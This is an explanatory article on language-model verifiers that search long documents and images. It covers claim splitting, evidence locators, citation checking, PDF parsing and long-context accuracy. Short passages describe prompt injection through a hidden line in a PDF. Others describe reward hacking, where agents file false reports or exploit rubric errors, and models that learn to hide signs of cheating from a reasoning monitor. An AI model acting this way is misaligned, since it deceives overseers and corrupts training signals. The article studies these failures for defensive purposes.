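# Language-model verifiers that search long documents and inspect images, and how bad evidence corrupts their verdicts

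## What a tool-using verifier is and how one check runs

A verifier is a language model that decides whether a claim, or another model's answer, is correct. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it read a question and write a reply. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The simplest verifier reads the claim and answers from memory. A tool-using verifier can first search a long document, open a page, enlarge part of a chart or query the web. The verifier's decision is called the verdict, and is typically "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence".

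Models handle text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. A model's context window is the span of tokens it can work from at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the Claude models, compares the window to a working memory, separate from what the model learned in training. Instructions, documents, images, tool results, and the model's own reply all take up space in the window.

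A verifier's tools are functions in ordinary software. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the function and gives its input, such as a search function and the words to search for. Code outside the model runs the function, and a part of that code called the formatter turns the result into the tool return, the text that the model reads. A model that works this way over several steps, choosing each step based on the last tool return, is an agent. Much of a verifier's tool use is retrieval, which means selecting from a larger collection the passages or pages that seem relevant to a query.

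### Judges, reward models and their uses

A verifier is a kind of language-model judge, a model that grades text with a score, a critique or a preference between two answers. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic arrangement as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where the judge $J$ receives an item $x$ and some context $C$, such as a marking scheme, and returns a verdict $\hat{y}$. The judge cannot add to $C$, so it has to guess if a fact it needs is in neither the context nor its own memory. A reward model is a judge whose scores train another model to produce highly rated answers more often.

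Fact-checking is the obvious use for a verifier, and citation checking is similar. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), an overview of self-improving AI systems, cites Mind2Web 2, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) in which an agentic judge checks source attribution. Verifiers can also grade free-text answers on benchmarks. *SAGE* (2025) presents a judge that grades short answers without an answer key by searching the web repeatedly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds two more uses, choosing among several candidate answers at run time and auditing after deployment.

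A verifier's errors spread furthest when it is used in training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit whatever the verifier wrongly passes (reward hacking). *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which introduces a verifier named Sauron, is partly motivated by this danger. Some reward models now have tools too. ARM-Thinker, for example, can crop images and fetch document pages.

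### From FacTool to agents that judge

*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) describes an early tool-using fact-checker that extracts the claims from a text, turns each into queries, sends the queries to a tool, collects the evidence, and judges whether claim and evidence agree. The tool varied with the task, from Google Search for general knowledge to a Python interpreter for arithmetic and Google Scholar for citations. It helped much more with citations than with general knowledge. Of 186 model-written citations, 153 were wrong. GPT-4 checking from memory passed most of those and reached an F1 of 36.7 (a score out of 100 that falls both when a checker passes false claims and when it rejects correct ones), against 95.2 with Google Scholar. On general knowledge the scores were 86.6 from memory and 89.1 with the tool. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, split long answers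 into single facts, rewrote each fact to stand on its own, dropped the irrelevant ones and by default ran five Google searches for each of the rest. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on 786 facts from biographies in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, it agreed with human annotators 84.5 per cent of the time. Each answer cost $0.49 and took nearly 29 minutes to check. Their own checker, which tried a Wikipedia page first and ran one search for whatever remained, reached 89.3 per cent for about 7 cents per answer. They suspect that SAFE's search snippets lacked context and that extra searches mostly added duplicates and noise. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) coined that name for agents that evaluate other agents. Its judge inspected the files that coding agents had produced and matched the consensus of three human experts about 90 per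 cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a plain language-model judge. By January 2026 the word "agent" covered many designs, which an earlier version of the survey by You and colleagues sorted by autonomy, from fixed workflows, through judges that react to what they find, to judges that rewrite their own criteria.

The November 2026 version of the survey defines an agentic judge as one in which at least one operation obtains evidence, verifies a specific point, or reassesses a judgement using the findings of another check, and the result feeds into the verdict. Asking several copies of a model for a score and taking a vote does not qualify. A fixed pipeline such as FacTool can count as an agentic judge, even though it never changes its plan.

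A judge that meets this definition is not necessarily more accurate than one without tools. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three reward models that reason without tools on RM-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two fixed answers. One agentic judge came first with 83.7 per cent, but the other four scored between 50 and 67, below all three models without tools, which scored 70 to 74. This is good evidence against assuming that tools always help, but weak evidence about document checking, because the systems differ in their underlying models and training, and fixed pairs of answers give a judge little reason to look for evidence.

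### One check, step by step

In an invented example, a company publishes a 214-page annual report, and another model writes in a summary that the company's emissions fell 12 per cent in 2025. No sentence in the report contains that figure. A bar chart on page 131 shows 500,000 tonnes for 2024 and 440,000 for 2025. In a footnote on page 188, the company explains that it raised its 2024 total from 470,000 to 500,000 tonnes because the first count had missed a plant. A table of key figures on page 9 still shows the old 470,000 beside the 440,000 for 2025.

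Suppose the verifier has the same tools as the agent in *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues at Amazon, 2026). It can consult a catalogue of the document's sections, figures and tables, search the text, open a page, figure or table, and submit a final answer. The check might run like this.

1. The verifier starts with the claim and the catalogue. It reasons that it needs two yearly totals and searches the text for "emissions".
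2. The tool return lists page 9 and page 188, with a short excerpt from each. Page 131 is absent, because the chart's numbers exist only inside a picture. The excerpt from page 9 gives 470,000 and 440,000, a fall of 6.4 per cent. A verifier that stopped here would reject a correct claim, which is a false alarm.
3. The catalogue lists an emissions chart on page 131. The verifier opens it, reads 500,000 and 440,000, and now has two different totals for 2024.
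4. It opens page 188, where the full footnote settles which total is current.
5. It computes (500,000 − 440,000) / 500,000 = 12 per cent and returns "supported", with two locators, the exact addresses of its evidence: the chart on page 131 and the footnote on page 188.

You and colleagues put this loop into four expressions:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad o_t = \Omega(a_t), \quad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), \quad \hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

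The state $s_t$ is the information the verifier has at step $t$. In the example, $s_0$ is the claim and the catalogue. The policy $\pi$ chooses the next action $a_t$, such as the search. The environment returns $o_t$, the update $u$ adds it to the state, and after the last step $g$ turns the accumulated state into a verdict. The verifier in the example makes three lookups before giving its verdict. Ak and colleagues capped their agent at eight tool calls per question, and the median was two.

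### Why tools instead of the whole file

The report would probably fit in a current model's context window. Anthropic's *PDF support* puts a typical page at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, so 214 pages would take 321,000 to 642,000 tokens, and most current Claude models can hold a million. But the model also receives an image of every page, and Anthropic's *Vision* gives a maximum of 4,784 tokens per image on recent models. If every page reached that maximum, the images alone would exceed the million-token window.

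Tools can reduce the number of tokens a verifier reads, and sometimes they also improve its accuracy. Ak and colleagues compared models with tools against models given the whole document, using 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored 0.625 with tools while reading about 20,000 tokens per question, and 0.522 with the whole PDF while reading 80,000. The benefit depended on the model. The small Qwen3.5-4B scored lower with tools than with images of all the pages (0.471 against 0.526) and used more than twice as many tokens, presumably because it navigated badly. The models were answering questions rather than verifying claims, but both tasks involve much the same reading.

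Tools may be unnecessary for short documents. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes them as pure overhead on electronics datasheets of up to 65 pages. But on a 397-page datasheet, two of three models could not take in the file without tools, and the third needed 208,000 tokens in a single call. With tools, all three found the five target values exactly.

Anthropic also warns that accuracy falls as the window fills, which is known as context rot. Length may not be the main cause. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a fact in filler text and asked five small models to retrieve it. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above when nothing contradicted the fact, but dropped to between 0.25 and 0.52 when at least one sentence gave a conflicting value for the same item. The 470,000 on page 9 is such a value. Liu's models had at most 3 billion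 parameters and the task was artificial, so the size of the effect should not carry over to large models. Tools do not remove the problem, because a search can return the conflicting value first, as it did above, and tool results accumulate in the window. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four flagship models gave up or settled for doubtful wrong answers long before their windows were full.

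Tools have two further advantages that have little to do with length. The Claude system shrinks large images before the model processes them, and Anthropic cautions that small text may become illegible. A tool that crops a chart and sends it alone keeps the axis labels readable. Tool calls also leave a record of which lines the model read, which doesn't exist when the model receives the whole file. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) gave their agent tools to search a 780-page government financial report, outline it and read chosen lines, even though the report would have fitted in a million-token window. Anyone can rerun those calls and see which lines the agent had seen when it answered.

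### Support and truth

The verdict in the example covers only whether the report supports the claim, not whether emissions really fell by 12 per cent. If the company's meters read too low, or it failed to count a second plant in 2025, the report can support the claim even though it is false. Page 9 alone doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true.

Chern and colleagues observed in 2023 that earlier research usually asked either whether given evidence supports a claim or whether the claim is true. Confusing the two questions distorts results. FActScore, another checker from 2023, compares each fact in a biography with a single Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues describe how it labelled as "unsupported" a statement in a biography of Lanny Flaherty that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page supports the statement but Flaherty's does not, so the label is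 correct for Flaherty's page but a false alarm if read as a verdict on whether the statement is true. The annotators in that study judged truth using the whole internet, and FActScore agreed with them on only 70 per cent of facts. Some of the disagreement arises because FActScore checks only whether one page supports each fact.

The question being checked also determines which source the verifier should use. According to *HalluLens* (2025), live web search suits checking facts against current information, but testing whether a model strays from its training data requires a fixed reference. FacTool's citation check confirms only that a paper with the given title, year and authors exists, not that the paper supports the sentence citing it or that the sentence is true.

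### Where a check can fail

A check like the one on the annual report can go wrong at five points.

- The search misses the evidence. The verifier may never open page 131, and its answer may give no hint of the gap. In *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive search through document collections, 184 of 200 runs by OpenAI's Codex agents ended without acknowledging that the search was incomplete.
- The verifier has the right page and misreads it, or the software has already garbled the page. In the financial report that Tamang and colleagues used, an interest rate printed as 11.00 per cent came out of the PDF converter as 1100, with the decimal point in the cell below.
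- The tool's output text misleads. Suppose a text search for "12 per cent" finds no match. A formatter could report that as "the document contains no such figure" or as "no match in the text; charts not searched". The internal result is identical, and only the first wording invites a verdict of refuted.
- The verifier weighs good evidence badly. FacTool, running on the ChatGPT of 2023, retrieved the information that a man in San Francisco had created the modern fortune cookie, and concluded that the cookie was not invented in the United States.
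- Someone has tampered with the source. A forger could redraw the bars on page 131, or hide a line in the PDF that tells any model reading it to approve the company's figures. The second trick is prompt injection, text planted so that a model takes it for an instruction, and a verifier that opens outside documents exposes itself to it with every call.

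## Splitting a text into claims and tying each verdict to its evidence

The emissions check concerned one claim, but a model-written summary often makes several in one sentence. Suppose the summary of the annual report had read, "Emissions fell 12 per cent in 2025 because the company closed two coal boilers, an impressive result." The chart and the footnote support the 12 per cent figure. They contain nothing about boilers, and no document could establish whether the result is impressive. A single verdict on the whole sentence would either accept the unsupported claim about the boilers or reject the correct figure. Checkers such as FacTool and SAFE avoid this by splitting the text into claims and judging each one separately.

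### From sentences to claims

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a four-stage method for splitting a text into claims. A language model carries out every stage except the first.

1. Ordinary software cuts the text into sentences and gives each one some of its neighbours as context.
2. The model discards sentences that contain nothing to verify and trims the unverifiable parts from the others. Here it would drop "an impressive result".
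3. The model looks for wording with more than one possible reading. If the context would lead most readers to the same reading, the model rewrites the sentence to make it explicit. Otherwise it sets the sentence aside.
4. The model splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own, and puts any context it has added in square brackets.

A model might split the example into "[The company's] emissions fell 12 per cent in 2025 [compared with 2024]", "[The company] closed two coal boilers" and "The closures caused the fall [in emissions]". The brackets mark words the model inferred, which can also be wrong. Claims taken from tables need their units too. If a cell reads 440, the claim has to include "thousand tonnes" from the column heading.

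Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only if restoring it would change the verdict. In one of their examples, John Smith expresses support for government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. A verifier given only "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim, although the original sentence was correct. By contrast, "the court" that halted the Florida recount doesn't need to be named more fully, because only one court fits that description.

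To measure how often missing context changes a verdict, researchers wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions separately, and compared the verdicts. On answers from Microsoft Copilot, checked with Google Search, the missing context changed the verdict for 11.5 per cent of the claims extracted by Claimify and for 11.9 to 13.0 per cent with three other methods. Some of these changes may be search noise, since different wordings return different pages. For another 7.9 per cent of Claimify's claims, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, the verdict on "Miller has been described as an architect" could be right but rest on evidence about a building architect named John Miller, when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and Trump's immigration policies.

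### How splits go wrong

Splitting a claim can also lose the relationship between its parts. In the boiler example, emissions may have fallen and the boilers may have closed, but the fall may have had another cause. If the splitter returns only those two facts, the "because" goes unchecked. To prevent this, the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a separate step that identifies relationships between the parts before the split. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) keeps the pieces, because they make a check easier to inspect, but scores the evidence against the full claim again at the end.

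Some claims never reach the verifier. Metropolitansky and Larson broke sentences into small elements of information and measured the share of verifiable elements that each method's claims covered. Claimify covered 87.6 per cent, and VeriScore, a more cautious extractor, covered 56.1 per cent. DnD covered 92.2 per cent, but it also turned about four fifths of the unverifiable elements into claims. Claimify misses some elements by design, because it sets aside a whole sentence when any part remains ambiguous, even if the other parts are clear. A verifier built this way should list what it did not check, or readers will assume that those parts passed.

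Splitting also has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two obvious claims, but one could also extract "California exists". If a text's score is the share of its claims that are supported, such trivial claims raise the score without making the text more accurate.

Whether splitting a text improves verdicts depends heavily on the evidence supplied with each claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims and had annotators mark the news sentences relevant to each. Splitting improved the verdict on the whole rumour when the model received each sub-claim with its own sentences, but failed to help and often hurt when the model received the full evidence again after every sub-claim. A verifier that splits a text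 should therefore run a separate search for each claim. Akhter and colleagues also found that, among errors in the sub-verdicts, a cautious "unverified" did much less damage to the final verdict than a confident wrong answer.

These results came from one 14-billion-parameter model with hand-picked evidence, so they show what good matching can achieve rather than how well a working search would perform. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the wider evidence on splitting as mixed and found no criterion that guarantees a split preserves truth. It adds that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the words state. For example, if a company reports a 12 per cent fall in emissions but omits that it sold a fifth of its plants, readers may wrongly infer progress, and checking the separate claims would not catch the error.

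### Choosing the verdict labels

If pages 9 and 131 of an annual report give different totals for 2024, a verifier that has seen both pages but not the footnote explaining the difference has conflicting evidence. If it has found neither page, it doesn't have enough evidence. A verifier that can only answer "supported" or "refuted" has to guess in both cases, and readers can't tell from the verdict that it guessed.

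The two extra labels also call for different responses. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, points out that more retrieval can repair missing evidence but cannot repair a real conflict, because the verifier already has both sides. (In the annual report a further page did settle the matter, but that page explained the conflict away. Many conflicts have no such footnote.)

Offering the labels does not ensure that models use them. Xu took 150 claims that the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC labels as conflicting and gave the judges all the annotators' evidence, so failed searches could not explain the results. Judges with no "conflicting" label picked a side on more than 84 per cent of the claims. Given only the names of four labels, four models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 still picked a side on 59 to 64 per cent. Detailed instructions and three worked examples reduced this to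 between 21 and 48 per cent. On the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence contained a general refutation and an exception for lung patients wearing N95 masks for long periods, but a panel of three judges returned "refuted" with a mean confidence of 0.96.

When Xu asked the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of them correctly said it did on about two thirds of the claims where they had picked a side. This suggests that asking about conflict as a separate question may help, but only partly. Making the judges break the claim down before giving a verdict recovered about half of the errors, and the strongest judge made most of its gain by also labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting. All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and no one has independently validated its "conflicting" class.

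Other label sets grade the degree of support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks clinical claims against quotations from guidelines, uses "fully supported", "partially supported", "not supported" and "contradicted". If the quotation contradicts even one point of the claim, the verdict is "contradicted". When the judge cannot decide between two labels, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. This rule causes some false alarms but reduces false acceptances, which seems the right trade-off in medicine.

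*DiVA* (Huang, Yang and Arase, 2026) goes further and replaces labels with a continuous score, because a two-way verdict treats slight and gross errors alike. Its verifier searches for evidence, condenses it, and passes the result to a scorer trained to rank answers. Given three answers to a general-knowledge question, the verifier identified the most factual one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the same base model with search but without the trained scorer. The comparison favours DiVA, because its training data included the training split of one of the test sets. Human annotators agreed on the rankings only 65 per cent of the time, so fine distinctions are hard for people as well. A score is useful for choosing among answers, but users cannot tell from it whether to search again or call in a person.

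### Sauron: evidence first, verdict second

A label alone doesn't show why a verifier chose it. Sauron, the verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, accepts a proposed verdict only when separately checked evidence supports it. Researchers at Scale AI and the University of Arizona built it to grade the work of AI agents, but the method would work equally well on documents.

Sauron receives the user's request, the agent's final reply, the state (the files and stored data the agent left behind), the trace (a log of every message and tool call) and a rubric (a list of criteria). It marks each criterion "met" or "unmet". In the running example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a house-fund report, and the agent replies that it has done so. One of the 30 criteria requires the Amazon total in the saved report to match the account data the agent retrieved.

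1. Planning. A small model groups criteria that probably share evidence and writes a short guide to where things are. The guide can direct the search but cannot count as evidence.
2. Bounded queries. The state and the trace stay outside the context window. A model called the investigator searches them broadly, then reads particular values, and no tool return may exceed 24,000 characters. It finds an Amazon total of \$1,147 in the saved report and \$1,832.48 in the account data.
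3. Evidence atoms. The investigator submits each finding as $a = (x, t, \ell)$, where $x$ is the claim, $t$ the type of evidence and $\ell$ the locator. For a criterion about the savings goal, $x$ is "the stored house-fund goal is 20,000 dollars", $t$ is a match with a stored value, and $\ell$ is the address `budget.house_fund.goal`.
4. Checking. Software fetches the content at the locator afresh. It compares exact values mechanically, so a claim that a lookup returned \$200 fails if the log shows \$250. Claims that need interpretation, such as what the report blames for the overspending, go to an isolated model call that receives only the claim and the cited content. If the locator leads nowhere, the atom fails. The investigator gets the reason for each rejection and can try again.
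5. Finalizing. The investigator proposes a verdict and cites its atoms. A finalizer accepts the verdict only if the verified atoms support it. The two Amazon totals differ, so the criterion is unmet.
6. The receipt. Sauron stores the verdict and its rationale with the atoms and their locators, so that a person can open the report and the log and compare the two totals directly.

Sauron also does not treat a search with no matches as proof that something never happened. For example, to establish that an agent never called a certain tool, Sauron has to go through every recorded call.

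The main test used 100 recorded runs by a personal-assistant agent and 2,586 criteria with human labels, about 30 per cent of them unmet. The measure was F1 again, this time on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines precision $P$ (the share of "unmet" verdicts that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of truly unmet criteria that the verifier finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97, for an F1 of 0.96. Gandalf, the strongest earlier system, had an F1 of 0.92 and cost 30 per cent more. Sauron disagreed with the human labels on 65 criteria and Gandalf on 121. The two human annotators had disagreed with each other on 5 per cent of the criteria before a senior colleague settled the differences, so there is little room to improve on Sauron's score.

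Gandalf had no access to the trace, which explains part of the gap. When the researchers removed the trace from Sauron's input, its F1 fell by 0.15 on a smaller mixed test. Switching off the checks on claims lowered F1 by only 0.03 and made the system 40 per cent cheaper. Most of Sauron's accuracy therefore comes from having access to the right records. The checks add a little accuracy and make the receipts trustworthy.

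In a second test, the researchers built 637 pairs, each with a clean control run and a version containing a planted fault, across 13 kinds of fault. In some pairs the agent claimed an action it never took, and in others a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the final state. Sauron caught 97 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 per cent of the controls. Gandalf, even when given the full trace, caught 74 per cent and raised false alarms on 7 per cent. Sauron was weakest on actions in the wrong order, where its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by only 69 percentage points.

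Scale AI's own researchers ran these comparisons, and both tests use an internal corpus of English-language runs by a single agent, Claude Opus 4.8. TRAIL, a public set of agent logs whose errors other people had annotated, provides some outside support. Sauron beat both rival judges there too, although with GPT-5.6 Sol it cost about twice as much as either. Of the 65 disagreements in the main test, 48 arose because Sauron interpreted a criterion more strictly than the annotators did, for instance by rejecting a date that lacked its year, and good evidence cannot resolve such differences in interpretation.

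Sauron's handling of unfinished work is harder to defend. If its budget runs out, it marks any open criterion "unmet" and notes that evidence is missing. The researchers call this conservative, which is true for a criterion such as "the report states the correct total". But some criteria describe misconduct, such as an unauthorised change to a subscription, and marking those "unmet" clears the agent before the investigation is finished. Only two of the 65 disagreements came from exhausted budgets, so the problem was rare in this test, but a third label for criteria left open would remove it.

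### Checking citations

A citation is the writer's pointer to a source, and it can fail in several ways. The cited work may not exist, or the citation may give the wrong details for it. The work may also not contain the claim, contain only a weaker version of it, or be out of date.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests whether verifiers can tell if cited works exist and if their details are correct. The benchmark has 2,526 reference entries, and the faulty ones cover 14 kinds of error, from invented papers to swapped authors. It does not test whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. Verifiers that worked from memory differed most in how often they flagged real references as faulty, from 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 70 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

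Database lookups raised both detection and false alarms. GPT-5.1 caught 97 per cent of faulty references, up from 84 per cent, but its false alarms rose from 41 to 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms rose more, from about 13 to 43 per cent. Every database lacks some real papers, but the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, an inference that Sauron's rule on absence forbids.

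Kim and colleagues got much better results by having their rule-based tool, bibtex-updater, check every reference first and pass only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, this caught 99 per cent of faulty references with 3.7 per cent false alarms. They developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they rightly present the result as an upper bound.

False alarms matter so much because faulty references are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 references are faulty, roughly the rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 49 real ones, so about five of every six flags would be false alarms. The ranking of verifiers also depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a fabrication, which conferences have not agreed on.

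A citation can name a real work and get every detail right, yet still fail to support the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered genuine citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, substituting another case or changing only the page number within the same case. The models received the text of the cited page, so they didn't have to search for it. Across 14 model configurations, they caught 93 to 100 per cent of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 per cent in opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs.

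For about two thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 invented a justification for accepting the citation. In one example, a brief quoted a doctrine that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the altered page number led to a passage about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page explicitly contained such a statement. The models seem to have recognised the right case and topic and checked no further.

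A stricter prompt, telling the models to look for the quoted words and ignore mere similarity of topic, raised detection on court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also raised false alarms by one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of this checking does not need a language model. In 92 per cent of the cases where GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation containing a direct quotation, the quoted words were not on the page, which a plain text search would have shown. Verma's numbers may slightly understate the models' ability, since legal analysts agreed with the intended labels on only 84 to 88 per cent of a small sample, and some altered pages may support the claim by chance.

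Unsupported citations are common in everyday use. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citing sentences with the pages they cited. Overall, 30.6 per cent of the citations distorted their source, with individual models ranging from 12 to 45 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, did all the grading and agreed well with people on a sample of 200. But if it shares the tendency Verma found to accept whatever is on topic, the true share of distorted citations is higher.

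Overstatement is harder to spot because most of the claim is right. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on judicial work, includes a ruling that explains why a mortgage contract was void. A summary of the ruling added that treating such contracts as void is better than treating them as voidable, a position the court never took. GPT-4o accepted the summary. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows why a verifier should check that the source supports the strength of a claim as well as its subject.

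A source can also support a claim but no longer apply. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a newer document has replaced a cited one. When given a correct record of replacements, the judges did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some entries from the record, the judges caught fewer of the affected citations than when they had only the documents, and they usually did not mention that entries were missing.

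### When a wrong verdict becomes a reward

When a verifier's scores serve as rewards in training, a false alarm discourages correct work, and a false acceptance encourages whatever slipped through.

Scattered errors mostly slow learning, but errors that follow a pattern are worse because they allow reward hacking. For example, an agent might succeed at a task 60 per cent of the time when it tries, while its verifier judges all honest attempts correctly but accepts 70 per cent of confident false reports. The agent then earns more on average by filing a false report than by doing the work. At first the verifier looks very accurate because the agent rarely files false reports. Training then makes them common, and the verifier's accuracy falls sharply even though the verifier has not changed.

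This has happened in experiments. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* cites 2026 work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models trained on rubric scores exploited the verifier's errors and earned higher rewards without doing the tasks better. It also cites evidence that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning can learn to hide the signs of cheating, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account. Wrongly rejecting correct answers also does harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites TinyV, whose developers report that reducing these rejections improves the training of reasoning models.

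The citation studies suggest how training a model on a flawed judge's verdicts could go wrong. A model rewarded by Verma's judges would have to cite the right case but not necessarily the right page. GPT-5.1, working from memory, flagged 76 per cent of the real 2024 and 2025 papers in a supplementary HALLMARK test, so a model trained on its verdicts might learn to avoid recent research. Nobody has run either experiment, and Sauron's developers haven't trained a model on its verdicts either. They wrote the 13 kinds of fault themselves, and a model in training could produce other kinds.

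## Finding the evidence in a long document

After splitting a text into claims, the verifier has to find the passages that bear on each one. A citation may name the page, but otherwise the verifier must search the document. A text search can find only what software extracted when it converted the file to text.

### Turning pages into text

A PDF stores instructions for placing characters on a page, and a scan stores only a picture. Neither reliably records which words form a sentence or which heading a number belongs to, so parsing software must rebuild that structure. It locates text blocks, tables and figures, reads the characters in scanned areas using optical character recognition (OCR), and puts everything in reading order. Most search systems then cut the text into chunks of a few hundred tokens and index them.

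Developers often judge parsers by the share of characters they get right, but a parser with a high score can still lose important information. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract with a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of \$2,000 a day. The older terms, 90 days and \$5,000, are still on the page but crossed out. The parser got every character right but dropped the lines, so the text read "\$5,000 \$2,000 per day". The model that received this text attributed the conflicting terms to drafting errors in the contract. A verifier checking a claim that the penalty is \$5,000 would find that figure in the right clause and might pass the claim.

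To measure such losses, the researchers collected 570 business documents, most of them hard to parse, and ran ten parsers on them. The rest of the system stayed the same, with a search picking ten passages and GPT-5 answering questions from them. The table gives the drop, in percentage points, when text from PaddleOCR-VL, the best parser overall, replaced hand-corrected text.

| Difficulty | Evidence found by the search | Correct answers |
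|---|---|---|
| Very wide or very long pages | −22 | −20 to −22 |
| Several columns | −20 | −32 |
| Tables that run across pages | −11 | −22 |
| Meaning carried by formatting | −11 | −41 |

On very wide or long pages, the search failed to find the right passages, so fewer answers were correct. When the meaning depended on formatting, the search usually still found the right passage, but the extracted text no longer contained the answer. Scattered damage did less harm. Parsers averaged only about 80 per cent on watermarked pages, but 90 per cent of the answers were right because the model could fill the gaps from context. This is riskier in a verifier, which might fill in a damaged figure with the one from the claim it is checking.

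Across all the documents, accuracy was 73.5 per cent with machine-read text and 89.8 per cent with hand-corrected text. The paper elsewhere gives 100 per cent for the corrected text, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Switching to keyword search or a different embedding model changed the pattern little, so better search does not make up for bad text. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) reviews earlier studies that also found that recognition errors make both retrieval and answers less accurate.

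Better parsing also helps agents. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, many of them old scans full of nested tables. Agents either extracted the text from the PDFs themselves or received it from a parser made by Databricks, the researchers' employer. The parsed text raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 48 to 54 per cent, GPT-5.4's from 36 to 56 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 18 to 29. It also cut the average time per question from 24 minutes to 4.

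Databricks was testing its own product, and its researchers removed the searchable text that many of the PDFs already contained, which made the raw files harder to read than they would be in practice. But they also dropped every question that two earlier agents could both answer using the Databricks text, which put their parser at a disadvantage. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Even the parsed text contained misread numbers, shifted columns and missing footnotes, so a verifier should keep the page images next to the text and open the image before basing a verdict on a single number.

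### Reading the whole file

Putting the entire file in the context window removes the search step, so no page gets left out. But it is expensive, because most models process everything in the window to produce each new token. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on rented hardware for *You don't need long context*. Each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

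Context rot, the loss of accuracy as the input grows, can begin long before the context window is full. *General Decision Models* (2026) tests Jev, a model that answers only by choosing from fixed options, much as a verifier chooses a label. Its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 93.5 per cent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 per cent at around 20,000. Two general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, also got worse, and all three made least use of evidence in the middle of the input. Some of Jev's drop may be due to harder questions, since the long examples were not padded copies of the short ones. But all three models also lost accuracy as inputs grew in tests the researchers ran at several set lengths.

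Larger inputs show the same trend. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, although one lost nothing. Most also invented more answers about things the documents never mention. GLM 4.5 Air invented such answers 3 per cent of the time with the shorter input and 12 per cent with the longer one. In a verifier, such an error becomes a false acceptance. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents, most models completed over 70 per cent of tasks when the material filled 8,000 tokens, but their scores dropped quickly as it grew. At the longer settings, the leading closed models were two to three times as accurate as open ones.

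Belcak and colleagues compared whole-file reading with selective reading on seven benchmarks, using GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5. For selective reading, they stored the input as text files and gave the model ordinary search commands and a tool that returns at most 8,000 characters at a time. One task was to rank industries by breaches of consumer rules, excluding broadcasting, using four documents totaling about 404,000 characters. The agent searched for phrases such as "infringement notices", received line numbers, and read 28 lines around the matches.

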